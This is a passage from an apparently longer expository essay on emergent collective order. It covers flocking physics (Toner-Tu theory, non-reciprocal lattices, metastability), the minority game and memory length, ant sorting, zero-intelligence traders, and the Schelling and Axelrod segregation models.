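On a plane, then, averaging over a larger patch does not reduce the error. A more careful calculation shows that the error grows as √(ln *r*), which is extremely slow but has no limit, so the pointers cannot keep long-range order. In three dimensions the error shrinks as the patch grows, and pointers can agree without moving. Movement is therefore not a general requirement for long-range order, even in thermal equilibrium, and the puzzle concerns only flat surfaces and lines.

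### How walkers spread their errors

When a patch of walkers heads slightly to one side, it drifts sideways through the flock and meets new neighbours. The distance it drifts is its error in direction multiplied by the time. If walkers' errors stayed the same size, as pointers' errors do, the drift would grow in proportion to time and soon exceed spreading without this stirring, which grows only as the square root of time. Toner's summary is that flocks can agree because "by their motion, they stir themselves."

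The calculation therefore needs a new estimate of how far an error spreads. After time *t*, the patch has a sideways width *w*. Its length along the direction of travel still grows as √*t*, because small errors in direction hardly change how fast anyone moves forward. The patch then contains about *w*√*t* people, who make *w*√*t* × *t* errors. Taking the square root and dividing by the number of people gives a share per person of *t*^(1/4)/*w*^(1/2).

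The width must also equal the distance this error makes the patch drift, so *w* = *t* × *t*^(1/4)/*w*^(1/2). The width therefore grows as *t*^(5/6), much faster than √*t*, and the error per person shrinks as *w*^(−1/5). A patch a thousand times wider has about a quarter of the error. The walkers' errors stay bounded however large the flock is, so they can keep a common direction.

Toner called this a handwaving argument. He and the physicist Yuhai Tu had published a fuller one in 1995, now usually called Toner-Tu theory. It treats the flock as a fluid with a density and a velocity at each place, and its equations were meant to contain every term that the symmetries allow and that matters at large scales. Toner later found that the original version had left out several such terms, so the exact power of −1/5 is not certain. Early simulations agreed with it, but much larger ones by Mahault,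 Ginelli and Chaté, in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks* (2019), gave about −0.3, which means that errors shrink somewhat faster than predicted as the patch widens. The missing terms do not affect the conclusion that flocks on a plane can keep long-range order.

### What "no intelligence needed" means

Physicists have built many kinds of artificial self-propelled particles that flock, and Toner takes them as proof that flocking does not depend on "intelligent decision making". On this view, it is enough for each particle to have energy to keep moving and to turn towards its neighbours' heading.

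The theory does not require simple birds either. Giving them a short-term memory, a limited field of view or an attraction to one another changes only the numerical values in the equations, much as replacing water with oil changes the viscosity but not the laws of flow. The theory assumes that birds respond only to others nearby, have no inner compass, err equally to both sides and do not repeat the same error for long. Smarter birds, or birds with new abilities, could change the result only if they broke one of these assumptions, for example by having a magnetic sense.

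Agreeing on a direction is also a modest achievement, because the walkers settle on one at random from equally likely directions, and nothing in the model makes it a good one. The model assumes that the walkers push against fixed ground. Real birds push against air, which moves in response, and Toner notes that this changes the dynamics considerably.

### Agreement without movement

Toner reasoned that movement must be what stabilises the order, because it was the only difference between the two experiments. But walkers also use energy, change neighbours and influence one another unequally, and any of these might help stabilise the order even without movement.

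Dadhichi, Kethapelli and colleagues (2019) examined unequal influence in *Nonmutual torques and the unimportance of motility for long-range order*. Physicists call an interaction non-reciprocal when the action of A on B differs from the action of B on A (Fruchart and Vitelli, 2026, *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*). For example, a bird may respond more to the bird ahead than that bird responds to it, because of how birds see or how air flows around them.

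Dadhichi and colleagues placed arrows at the fixed points of a lattice and let each respond differently to the arrows in front of it and behind it. The large-scale equations have the same form as those for a flock in which births and deaths keep the density constant. A disturbance in direction travels through the lattice although the arrows stay in place, as a glider crosses the fixed cells of the Game of Life. If the arrows respond more strongly to those ahead, the disturbance travels towards the rear. This transport takes the same place in the lattice equations as movement does in the flock equations, and the researchers concluded that the lattice must have long-range order when the noise is low.

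If the inequality exceeds a threshold, however, the aligned state buckles. In preliminary simulations it gave way first to uneven patterns and then to disorder. The threshold is lower for units that have more inertia when they turn. Dadhichi and colleagues also showed that movement produces unequal influence even when two particles affect each other equally. A moving particle approaches those ahead and leaves those behind, so on average it interacts longer with the ones in front.

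Later lattice models gave each arrow a vision cone, so it responds only to neighbours within a certain angle of the direction it points in. Bandini, Venturelli and colleagues simulated three versions on a square grid, where each arrow has four neighbours.

- In the first, an arrow ignores any neighbour it cannot see, even one that sees it. This non-reciprocal model had long-range order at low temperature when the cone was wider than 90 degrees and not a full circle.
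- In the second, an arrow also responds to neighbours that see it, which makes the interaction reciprocal and puts the system in thermal equilibrium. The results were very similar.
- In the third, a pair interacts with a fixed strength if at least one of them sees the other. With cones wider than 180 degrees this model generally had only quasi-long-range order at low temperature. For cones just above 180 degrees, warming it produced long-range order.

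The second model has long-range order without movement or non-reciprocal influence. This does not contradict the Mermin-Wagner theorem, because the grid favours some directions. An arrow's 100-degree cone contains two neighbours if the arrow points within 5 degrees of a diagonal, and one otherwise. Aligned arrows therefore have the lowest energy when they point along a diagonal, so the environment supplies the direction in this model.

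The grid also complicates the test of Dadhichi and colleagues' prediction. In *Inescapable anisotropy of non-reciprocal XY models*, Dopierala, Chaté and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger non-reciprocal systems, the largest with at least several million arrows. They confirmed that unequal influence acts like self-propulsion. They also found that the grid pins the common direction even when the rule favours none, because random fluctuations are enough for the grid's axes to influence that direction.

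Their simulations also showed that the ordered state is metastable. It can last a long time, but a large enough chance disturbance will end it, just as the first ice crystal makes supercooled water freeze. The disturbance is an aster, a point towards which all the surrounding arrows turn. One aster triggers more, until the whole grid consists of shifting domains of inward-pointing arrows. Large systems that began in disorder always ended this way, even at a temperature of 0.1, far below the temperature at which earlier studies of small systems had estimated that order disappears. Those studies disagreed about which cone angles gave true long-range order, a disagreement that Dopierala and colleagues attribute to limited system size.

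Whether asters destroy the aligned order may depend on the rule for how arrows turn. In *Proactivity and pinning in the non-reciprocal XY model with vision anisotropy* (Bandini, Jelic and Gambassi, 2026), an arrow turns towards the neighbours it sees and also turns to see aligned neighbours better. The second tendency can stabilise the order and suppress asters, but many earlier models, including that of Dopierala and colleagues, left it out. The aligned state may therefore be stable under one rule and metastable under another. All these simulations used a grid, so they leave open whether fixed units could keep long-range order indefinitely on a surface that favours no direction.

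### Whether moving flocks are stable

Metastability also occurs in units that move. *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock* (2021) shows that one small fixed disk can reverse the direction of a very large two-dimensional flock, in much of the range of conditions where the flock is ordered. Particles heading the wrong way form a droplet that grows as it moves through the rest. In a large enough flock, a single obstacle can destroy the order, but this may not show up in small simulations. They usually join opposite edges of the simulated area, and, as *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (2026) explains, the reversed particles can wrap around and leave an orderly flock heading the other way.

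Freedom to turn in any direction gives a flock some protection against such droplets. In flocks whose members have only a few possible headings, the droplets always grow, and *Metastability of Discrete-Symmetry Flocks* (2023) concludes that the order is metastable in any number of dimensions. The same applies to flocks that can turn freely but whose surroundings favour certain directions. A favoured direction can give pointers on a flat surface long-range order, but it removes this protection from walkers. If no direction is favoured and the noise is low enough, the front of a growing droplet becomes unstable and the flock recovers, according to *How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks* (2026).

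*Metastability of Constant-Density Flocks* (2022) shows that asters can form and destroy a flock's order when its density cannot vary. These flocks obey the same equations as Dopierala and colleagues' lattices, which is why asters appear in both.

Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model*, ran very large simulations of the standard Vicsek model. On their noise scale, no flock stays ordered above 0.5, however dense it is. At noise levels between those of the disordered state and the evenly spread flock, the particles gather into dense bands that travel through a sparse, disordered background. At a noise of 0.2, Duan and colleagues put a small block of particles, 32 units by 5, facing the wrong way in a system of nearly 300 million. The block grew into a front thousands of units wide that kept advancing. The same happened in an evenly spread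 flock at a noise of 0.11, but flocks at the weakest noise appear to be stable.

Such collapses can also start spontaneously. Duan and colleagues saw one begin by chance in a simulation of about 32 million particles, but they describe these events as rare, and in other simulations they had to introduce the disturbance themselves. Small flocks have far fewer places for a droplet to start, so metastability may never matter to a flock of a few thousand birds. It does matter to the theoretical claim that moving flocks have long-range order at any size, which now seems secure only at low noise and in surroundings that favour no direction.

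Physicists also disagree about the equations. Chen and colleagues, in *The Inconvenient Truth about Flocks*, rejected parts of an earlier theory of two-dimensional flocks. Chaté and Solon defended it in *Comment on "The inconvenient truth about flocks" by Chen et al* (2025). One question is whether averaging preserves the total error in direction in a moving flock, as it does among pointers. Chaté and Solon argue that it must if no direction is favoured. *Response to the comment on The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025) gives liquid crystals as a counterexample, since they favour no direction either but their equations lack this property. The dispute was unresolved when Chaté and Solon replied again in June 2025, in *Continuing the discussion on "The inconvenient truth about flocks"*.

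### Obstacles and other fixed disorder

In the Vicsek model, each error is independent of earlier ones, so errors to the left and right tend to cancel over time. An environment can also cause errors that repeat. A bump in the ground may make every walker who crosses it veer left, and those errors will not cancel over time. Physicists call such fixed irregularities quenched, or frozen, disorder.

Toner, Guttenberg and Tu (2018), in *Hydrodynamic Theory of Flocking in the Presence of Quenched Disorder*, extended Toner-Tu theory by adding a fixed random push at each place. They predicted that flocks on a plane keep only quasi-long-range order, while flocks in three dimensions can keep long-range order if the disorder is weak. Simulations supported both predictions. By contrast, even very weak fixed disorder limits pointers in equilibrium to agreement over short distances, both on a plane and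 in three dimensions. Mobility therefore helps a group agree in a disorderly environment, but on a plane it does not restore full agreement.

The prediction for the plane is more certain for some flocks than for others. Disturbances in direction and disturbances in density travel along a flock at different speeds. If one moves forwards and the other backwards, the theory can be solved exactly at large scales. If both move the same way, the prediction depends on an assumption about which term in the equations dominates. The theory starts from an ordered flock and follows deviations from it, so it does not rule out the reversed droplets that a single obstacle can trigger.

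Chepizhko and colleagues had already simulated flocks among scattered obstacles in 2013, and also found quasi-long-range order on a plane. Among obstacles, agreement was strongest when the particles made moderate errors. One plausible reason is that some randomness mixes groups that obstacles have sent in different directions. Without obstacles, larger errors in the Vicsek model only reduce agreement, so the environment determines whether more accurate copying helps the group.

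In 2022 Chen, Lee, Maitra and Toner predicted that a flock on a plane can keep long-range order despite frozen disorder if it is incompressible, meaning so tightly packed that its density cannot change. If part of a flock turned aside on its own, it would raise the density on one side and lower it on the other. Neither can happen in an incompressible flock, so many of the deviations that would spoil the order cannot occur.

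## Simulations that vary how much agents remember, sense or reason

An agent-based model, such as Boids or the Vicsek model, is a simulation in which many agents follow rules and the researcher observes the overall result. A programmer can give simulated agents a longer memory or wider vision and run the program again, whereas a proof about agents has to cover every case at once.

Modellers often start with very simple agents and may never make them more complex. The usual advice, "keep it simple", is to begin with the simplest possible model and add detail only when that model fails. A model with few parts is easier to check, and the cause of any pattern it produces is easier to find. Some social scientists prefer "keep it descriptive", which means beginning with a model that follows the evidence closely, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and removing detail only when the model and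 the evidence justify it.

The two sides disagree about how to reach a good explanation, and neither side's advice establishes what agents must be like in the world. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, residents who want only about 30 per cent of their neighbours to resemble them can end up in sharply segregated districts. The model shows that segregation does not require strong prejudice, but not what caused segregation in any actual city, or that residents with more complicated motives would have mixed. A modeller has to vary the agents' simplicity to learn whether it matters.

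### A body steered by agents that cannot communicate

A fruit fly larva crawls towards a comfortable temperature without direction from its brain. Each body segment responds to temperature signals by compressing on one side or the other, which turns the larva. According to Quanta Magazine's *Smarter Parts Make Collective Systems Too Stubborn*, the physicist Neil Johnson saw a resemblance to models of financial traders, who also produce a joint result without a leader. Johnson's group then built a simulation to test how capable the parts of such a system should be.

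*Getting closer to the goal by being less capable* (Manrique, Klein and colleagues, 2019) simulates 101 agents that share one body. At each step, every agent pushes the body clockwise or anticlockwise. The body turns according to the difference between the numbers pushing each way, then moves a fixed distance. It turns 90 degrees if all the agents push the same way, and about 45 degrees if 76 push one way and 25 the other. The agents cannot communicate. After each turn they all receive the same signal, which is 1 if the body now points more directly at the target and 0 if it points further away.

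An agent with a memory of *m* stores the last *m* signals. It looks them up in a table, called a strategy, that lists one push for every possible history. With a memory of two, the possible histories are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the table has four rows. Each agent receives two strategies at random at the start and keeps them. It scores both by how well they would have done so far and uses the one with the higher score.

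The body has just enough steps to reach the target in a straight line. Manrique and colleagues measured how far from the target it finished, as a fraction of the starting distance, averaged over many random sets of strategies and histories. When the agents remembered one or two signals, the body zigzagged. It finished closest when they remembered about five, and farther away when they remembered more. This pattern held under two different rules for judging whether a turn had helped.

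The researchers attribute this to the number of possible strategies. With a memory of *m*, there are 2^*m* possible histories, and a strategy assigns one of two actions to each, so there are 2^(2^*m*) strategies.

| Signals remembered (*m*) | Possible histories | Possible strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

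When 101 agents choose from four strategies, many of them use the same one at the same time. They push together and turn the body too far, then do the same in the other direction. When the agents have long memories, their strategies have little in common and they push independently. The numbers pushing each way then typically differ by about ten, so the body turns roughly 9 degrees in a random direction at each step and its path approaches a random walk. When memories are of intermediate length, some agents form a crowd that uses similar strategies while others form an "anticrowd" that does the opposite. Their pushes largely cancel, so the body makes small corrections.

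Quanta Magazine describes the effect of long memories slightly differently. Agents that remember seven or more signals keep the same strategy for longer because they treat a short run of failures as an exception. Johnson called the resulting group "stubborn".

When Manrique and colleagues added noise by sometimes reversing the signal before the agents received it, the same intermediate memory length remained best, and its advantage over shorter and longer memories grew.

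Manrique and colleagues also filmed larvae crawling on a plate that ranged from 17.5 to 22°C, and compared how sharply the real and simulated paths curved. A statistical test could not reliably tell the two apart when the agents had a memory of three or four and received the wrong signal 45 to 50 per cent of the time, but it easily distinguished the larvae from agents that pushed at random. The match makes the model a plausible picture of how a larva steers, although the agents that steered best had a longer memory, of five. Manrique and colleagues say that they are not proposing a detailed model of the animal. They also suggest that the loss of efficiency at long memories may explain when evolution moved from decentralised bodies to ones with central control, but the simulation does not test this idea because its agents do not evolve.

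### The crowded bar and the minority game

The strategies in the steering model come from an older puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur. Each week, people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if it is not too full. They know the attendance in past weeks but cannot consult one another. No method of prediction can work for everyone, because if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. In Arthur's simulations, people switched between several simple ways of predicting attendance, and attendance hovered around the comfortable level.

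Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game. An odd number of players, *N*, each choose one of two rooms, and those in the less crowded room win a point. The players use the same kind of strategies as in the steering model, except that the history records which room won. More players win when they divide more evenly, so the measure of success is σ, the typical distance of a room's attendance from half the players. If 101 players choose at random, σ is about 5 players.

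Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated the game with between 11 and 1,001 players. They found that σ²/*N* depends approximately only on the ratio 2^*m*/*N*, and is smallest when this ratio is about 0.5. The best memory length is therefore the whole number nearest to log₂(*N*/2). This is six for 101 players, which matches the simulations, and nine for 1,001. A memory of seven or eight is thus too long for 101 players but too short for 1,001, so there is no fixed level of ability above which players become too clever to coordinate.

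Savit and colleagues also worked out why short memories do so badly. Suppose room 1 is the less crowded room after a certain history. Every strategy that recommended room 1 for that history gains a point. If the scores were otherwise level, every player with at least one such strategy will use it when the history comes up again. Each of a player's two strategies had an even chance of recommending room 1, so about three-quarters of the players have at least one that did. About 76 of the 101 players then choose room 1, and only the 25 in room 0 win. The strategies that recommended room 0 gain a point, the scores even out, and the choices are close to random the next time the history occurs. Large and small imbalances therefore alternate for each history, and the players do much worse than if they all tossed coins.

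The number of possible strategies does not explain why the best memory is five or six. With a memory of five, 101 agents hold 202 strategies out of 4.3 billion, and the chance that any two are identical is about 1 in 200,000. Crowds would already have disappeared at this length if they needed identical strategies. Moro explains in *The Minority Game* that players can act alike without having identical strategies. A strategy is a list of 2^*m* instructions, and only about 2^*m* lists can be thoroughly different from one another. When the players greatly outnumber these, groups with broadly similar lists form crowds. There are 32 thoroughly different strategies at a memory of five, 64 at six and 128 at seven, so the number passes 101 just where coordination begins to weaken.

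Moro's account also casts doubt on the idea that long memories do harm by making agents stubborn. In the minority game, when memory length is near the best for coordination, most players settle on one of their two strategies and never change again. When memories are much longer, players behave almost as if they were choosing at random. Stubbornness therefore accompanies good coordination in this game, and very long memories probably do harm by making players' choices unrelated to one another.

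The best memory length for the group also differs from the best for an individual. When all 101 players have a memory of four, the last four results do not help to predict the next winner, so no player wins more than half the time. The last five results do contain a usable pattern, which one player with a longer memory than the others could exploit. Each player therefore has a reason to acquire a longer memory, regardless of the effect on the group.

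### What the word "memory" measures here

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna tested whether players need to remember anything. At every step, Cavagna replaced the real history with a random string of *m* digits, the same for all players. For 101 players, the graph of σ against *m* was the same as in the original game. When each player received a different random string, the group coordinated no better than chance.

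So the players need a common signal, but it can be false. The value of *m* sets how many different signals a strategy can respond to, and Cavagna concluded that this number, rather than the ability to recall the past, produces the curve. The noise test by Manrique and colleagues is consistent with this, since false signals left the best memory length unchanged.

Others found that Cavagna's claim went too far. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* calculates how the results change because some histories come up more often than others in a real game, though it accepts that the game with invented histories is qualitatively similar. In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues ran simulations with up to about 3,000 players, where earlier ones had used about 100. They found that real and invented histories give different fluctuations when memories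 are short relative to the number of players. This does not revive the idea that players with long memories fail because they remember too much.

The way these models add capacity also limits what we can conclude from them. Agents in a population protocol can leave extra memory unused, and a player with a memory of six could in principle do the same by ignoring the oldest result. But players receive their strategies at random. A strategy based on six results ignores the oldest one only if 32 pairs of rows in its table match, which has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion. A longer memory therefore gives players a longer list of arbitrary instructions but no better way of choosing among them.

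Agents that could reason and communicate might do far better than the simulated ones. In the minority game, 101 players could agree on a rota that always sends 50 people to one room and 51 to the other, and rotates them so that everyone wins about equally often. No split can produce more winners, and Moro notes that the simulated players never achieve it, even at the best memory length. The rota would be a shared plan, so its order would not be emergent under De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, even though more players would win. The harm from extra memory in these models therefore applies to agents that cannot communicate, revise their strategies or understand the game. Whether extra memory also harms agents whose rules evolve, or language models competing for a scarce resource, is a separate question.

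### Ants that average over too large an area

An ant colony keeps its eggs, larvae, cocoons and food in separate places. In 1991 the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues reproduced this with simulated ants, and Parunak, who cited them in support of agents that forget, sets out the rules. An ant wanders at random and remembers the objects it met over roughly its last ten steps. If it comes across an egg with nothing in its jaws, it picks the egg up with probability

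(*a*/(*a* + *f*))²

where *f* is the share of its memory that eggs occupy and *a* is a constant. If it is already carrying an egg, it drops it with probability

(*f*/(*b* + *f*))²

where *b* is another constant.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3. An ant that has seen no eggs recently always picks up one it finds, since a lone egg is probably out of place. If eggs fill three-tenths of its memory, the chance of picking up another falls to 1 in 16, and the chance of dropping one it carries rises from 0 to 1 in 4. Small clusters that form by chance therefore keep most of their eggs and gain more. Ants occasionally move eggs from one cluster to another, so clusters can merge.

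Sorting stops when the ant's memory is too long. The ant estimates what lies around it from its recent encounters, averaging over an area whose size depends on how many steps it remembers and how long each step is. If its memory covers the whole nest, its estimate, *f*, is about the same everywhere, and the ant cannot distinguish a pile of eggs from bare floor.

The best memory length depends on the environment and on how the ant uses its memory. In a larger nest, the same ant could remember more steps before its memory mixed different places together. Deneubourg's ant gives an object it met ten steps ago the same weight as the one in front of it, and does not record where it saw either. An ant that gave more weight to recent sightings, or remembered places, could have a long memory and still detect a local pile. The failure of ants with long memories therefore shows that ants need local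 information to sort by this rule, but not that they need to be forgetful.

*Emergence of intelligent collective motion in a group of agents with memory* (2022) simulates agents that push and avoid one another as people in a crowd do. It calls their collective state intelligent if memory helps them reach their individual goals quickly. Memory had this effect under some of the model's settings but made the collective motion worse under others.

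### Traders who bid at random

Economists usually explain the efficiency of markets by traders' skill in pursuing profit. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of that skill a market needs to be efficient. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer and a seller agree on a price. Each buyer has a private value for the goods and each seller a private cost. A trade produces a total gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and a market is efficient if the traders collect nearly all the gains available.

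Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that named random prices. The programs had no memory, did not learn and did not try to make a profit. In one version of the market, they could name any price within a wide range. In the other, they could not trade at a loss, so a buyer could not bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller could not ask less than its cost. With this rule, the programs collected about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade on average, roughly as much as human traders in the same markets. Without it, they collected much less.

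The ban works because it makes traders' behaviour depend on their private values. Every trade must now produce a gain. Buyers who value the goods highly can bid over a wider range, so they are more likely to make a bid that a seller accepts, and sellers with low costs have the same advantage. The goods therefore tend to go from the sellers with the lowest costs to the buyers who value them most, though no trader intends this. The experiment shows the role of the environment unusually clearly, because the rules of exchange change while the traders stay equally unintelligent.

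The computer scientist Dave Cliff replied in 1997 that economists expect other patterns from a market besides efficiency, such as prices settling at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the goods at 100, and there are twice as many sellers as buyers. Sellers who fear being left out should undercut one another until the price falls to about 50. Zero-intelligence traders never undercut on purpose, so they trade at random prices between 50 and 100 however long the market lasts. They can still collect every possible gain, because each trade produces a total gain of 50 whatever the price.

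Cliff concluded that random traders approach the equilibrium price only in markets where supply and demand happen to suit them, as they roughly did in Gode and Sunder's. Cliff then gave traders a simple rule for raising or lowering their profit margins in response to recent bids and trades, and prices moved towards equilibrium in the markets where random traders had failed. Simple agents are therefore enough to make a market efficient if the market's rules are right, but reaching the equilibrium price can require agents that learn.

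The surroundings can help physical agents in a similar way. *Environmental Memory Boosts Group Formation of Clueless Individuals* (2023) simulates self-propelled units that cannot signal to one another or process information. They still gather into groups because their changing surroundings come to hold a memory that affects all of them, much as a scent trail does for ants.

### Particles that see and steer

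Physicists have begun to add senses to the self-propelled particles they use to study flocks. *Emergent Self-Organisation of Intelligent Active Particles* (Iyer, Goh and Gompper, 2026) reviews models in which each particle sees others within a cone in front of it and steers towards them, away from them or into line with them. Here, "intelligent" means that a particle senses its surroundings and changes course in response, even if it cannot plan or remember.

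In the basic model, particles move at a constant speed with some random error in direction. Each one steers towards the others in its cone of vision and aligns with those close by. If the cone is wide and the particles are slow, each one sees many others and has time to turn, so they form large clusters. If the cone is narrow and the particles are fast, each one mainly follows the particle directly ahead, so they form long thin swarms or even a single file. These patterns depend on vision, because the particles fill less than 1 per cent of the space and without steering would wander and rarely collide.

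Other additions produce further patterns:

- Some microscopic robots propel themselves only when they see enough others. A robot at the edge of a cluster stops if it faces outwards and pushes if it faces inwards, which holds the cluster together. If the direction in which they look differs from the direction in which they move, the model predicts that the whole cluster will rotate.
- Particles with behavioural inertia take time to start or stop turning. Flocks of such particles develop waves of high and low density that resemble those in flocks of starlings. A change of direction can also travel through the flock at a steady speed, as observers have found in some real flocks, instead of spreading ever more slowly as it does in the Vicsek model.

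These results count against the idea that extra capacity suppresses emergence, because each pattern depends on something that a simpler particle lacks. They provide less evidence about highly capable agents, because a particle with a cone of vision and some inertia is still very simple, and the physicists chose the steering rules themselves.

More capacity does not always improve the result either. In simulations of predators chasing prey, predators did best with a vision cone about 90 degrees wide. With a narrower cone they missed prey, and with one of 180 degrees or more they saw prey in so many directions that their path became erratic. This is close to Parunak's explanation of why longer-range sensors can hurt, since the predators average everything they see into one direction. A predator that could pick one target and ignore the rest might use the wider view without moving erratically.

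The behaviour of simulated pedestrians at a three-way junction also depends on how they use what they see. Each walker heads for a goal while steering to avoid others. When avoidance is weak compared with the pull of the goal, the streams cross almost unhindered. When it is strong and the walkers can see in all directions, they jam. With moderate avoidance and a view of less than 180 degrees, some walkers start moving with those coming the other way, forming small groups. The jam is as much an emergent pattern as the smooth crossing, even though it is less efficient.

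The effect of an ability can also depend on which agents have it. In simulations of one walker pushing through a crowd, the walker moved forward more slowly when it steered around people, but got through faster when the others saw it coming and moved out of the way in time.

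## Simulations that vary how much agents move

Two well-known models of society produce districts of similar people. In Thomas Schelling's, people move house but keep the same traits, while in Robert Axelrod's they stay where they are and their traits change. Other modellers have run the same rules with agents moving at many different speeds to find where a pattern appears or breaks down.

### Districts that form because people move

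Schelling (1971) ran the simulations in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* by hand and suggested that readers repeat them with coins. The simplest version places 70 people, 35 of each of two kinds, in a row in random order. Each person counts the four nearest people on either side as neighbours and wants at least half of them to be of their own kind. A dissatisfied person moves to the nearest spot that meets this demand, squeezing in between two others.

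```
start  oxoooxxoxooxxooxxxoxxoxxooxxooxxooxxoxoxooxxxoxxoooooxxxoooxooxxoxoxxo
end    ooooooooxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxooooooooooxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxooooooooooooooooxxxxxx
```

At the start, 26 of the 70 people are dissatisfied. The x second from the left has only five neighbours because it is near the end of the row, and only one of them is an x. It moves right past six people to a spot where four of its eight neighbours are x's. After all 26 have had a turn, eight others have become dissatisfied, and once those eight move, everyone is content. The row now consists of six blocks. More than 81 per cent of neighbours are of the same kind, and 30 people have no neighbour of the other kind.

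No agent required that much separation, since a row of alternating x's and o's would also have satisfied them all. The row becomes more separated than necessary because each move encourages others. An agent that moves makes its destination more attractive to its own kind and less attractive to the other.

Schelling got similar results on a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them empty. Agents who wanted half their neighbours to be like themselves ended up with about four-fifths like themselves. When they wanted only about a third, segregation was slight, although in many later versions of the model strong segregation begins at roughly that level. Agents can move only into empty squares, and Schelling found that leaving 25 to 30 per cent of the board empty gave them reasonable freedom to move.

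If nobody could move, the row would stay as it started, since a person's kind never changes. The model therefore requires movement by construction, and restricting movement is a more informative test. Schelling considered a row in which one kind is a small minority. Few spots have enough minority neighbours by chance, so if people can travel any distance, the whole minority converges on those few spots and forms very large blocks. Schelling then limited the distance and let anyone who could not reach a satisfactory spot settle for three similar neighbours out of eight. The minority gathered in smaller, more frequent clusters, which grew until everyone had as many similar neighbours as they had originally wanted. Because Schelling relaxed the demand as well as limiting the distance, the change in clustering can't be attributed to distance alone.

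### Districts that form although nobody moves

People who talk to each other tend to become more alike, yet differences between groups persist. To explain this, *The Dissemination of Culture* (Axelrod, 1997) places actors at fixed sites, which we can think of as villages. A village's culture is a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, and each feature takes one of several values, called traits. If there are five features with ten possible traits each, a culture can be written as a five-digit number.

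At each step the program picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. The chance that they interact equals the share of features they have in common. If they interact, the village copies one of the neighbour's traits that it lacks. In an example from Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a village with culture 82330 has a neighbour with 67730. They share the last two digits, so their chance of interacting is 40 per cent. If the village copies the first digit, it becomes 62330, and the chance rises to 60 per cent.

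Change stops when each pair of neighbours shares either every trait or none, and *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* shows that every run eventually reaches such a state. On a grid of 10 by 10 villages, the median over 100 runs was three separate regions, each with a single culture. With 15 traits per feature instead of ten, the average over ten runs was 20 regions. Adding features reduced the number of regions, because neighbours with more features are more likely to share at least one trait and so begin to converge.

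Imitation only makes two neighbours more alike, but permanent borders remain between neighbours with nothing left in common. A map of these villages would look much like Schelling's board, with blocks of similar neighbours separated by sharp edges, so such districts do not require mobility.

Mobility can even prevent emergent behaviours. In Sugarscape, a larger simulation built by Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein, agents walk about a landscape looking for sugar. An appendix to *The Complexity of Cooperation* describes how they switched off the walking, closely reproduced Axelrod's results, and then switched it on again. With 100 agents, five features and 15 traits, the fixed agents ended with 21.3 cultures on average and the moving agents with 1.1. With 30 traits, the moving agents ended with 2.2. In a more extreme version, the program paired agents at random wherever they were, and all ten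 runs with 15 traits ended in a single culture.

A fixed village that shares no traits with its neighbour can stay that way permanently. A moving agent keeps meeting new agents and eventually meets one that shares a trait with it. Movement also delayed agreement but made the final agreement wider. Fixed neighbours meet repeatedly and soon converge, whereas moving agents tend to separate before they finish copying each other.

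The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the number of neighbours also differed. The walkers spread over 2,500 squares around a single hill of sugar and had between zero and four neighbours at a time, while a fixed agent away from the edge always had four. Fixed agents do not always remain diverse. On a grid of 100 by 100 villages, Axelrod found only about two cultural regions, because a large territory takes so long to settle that most borders disappear first. According to the appendix, if completely different neighbours had even a small chance of interacting, one culture would eventually take over.

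### Three species that chase one another

In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) measured how much individuals can move before a pattern disappears. Each site on their square grid is empty or holds one individual of species A, B or C. A kills B, B kills C and C kills A, and each killing leaves an empty site. Individuals reproduce into adjacent empty sites. They also move, at a rate ε, by swapping places with a neighbour or hopping to an adjacent empty site.

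The researchers define mobility as *M* = 2ε/*N*, where *N* is the number of sites. It is proportional to the share of the grid that one individual typically explores in a unit of time. When killing and reproduction both happen at a rate of one per unit of time, the threshold is *M* = (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. On a 200 by 200 grid, the threshold is ε = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 40,000 / 2 = 9. On a 100 by 100 grid it is about 2.3, so individuals on a larger grid can swap places more often before mobility crosses the threshold.

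Below the threshold all three species survive and form rotating spirals, in which each species pursues the one it can kill. The width of the spirals grows with the square root of *M*. At the threshold the spirals become too large for the grid, and soon only one species is left. Each species is equally likely to survive. Chance would eventually eliminate species below the threshold too, but the expected time until that happens grows faster than the number of sites, so in a large population all three coexist for an extremely long time.

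Reichenbach and colleagues translated the threshold into real units for the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which compete in such a cycle. A dish 10 cm wide has an area of 10¹⁰ square micrometres, and the unit of time is 8,640 seconds for bacteria that go through ten generations a day. The critical mobility is therefore about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10¹⁰ / 8,640, or roughly 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* in very soft agar can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second, so one strain should take over the dish, while firmer agar should slow the bacteria enough for all three to survive. This prediction, which an experiment could test, makes the outcome depend on a property of the environment, the stiffness of the gel.

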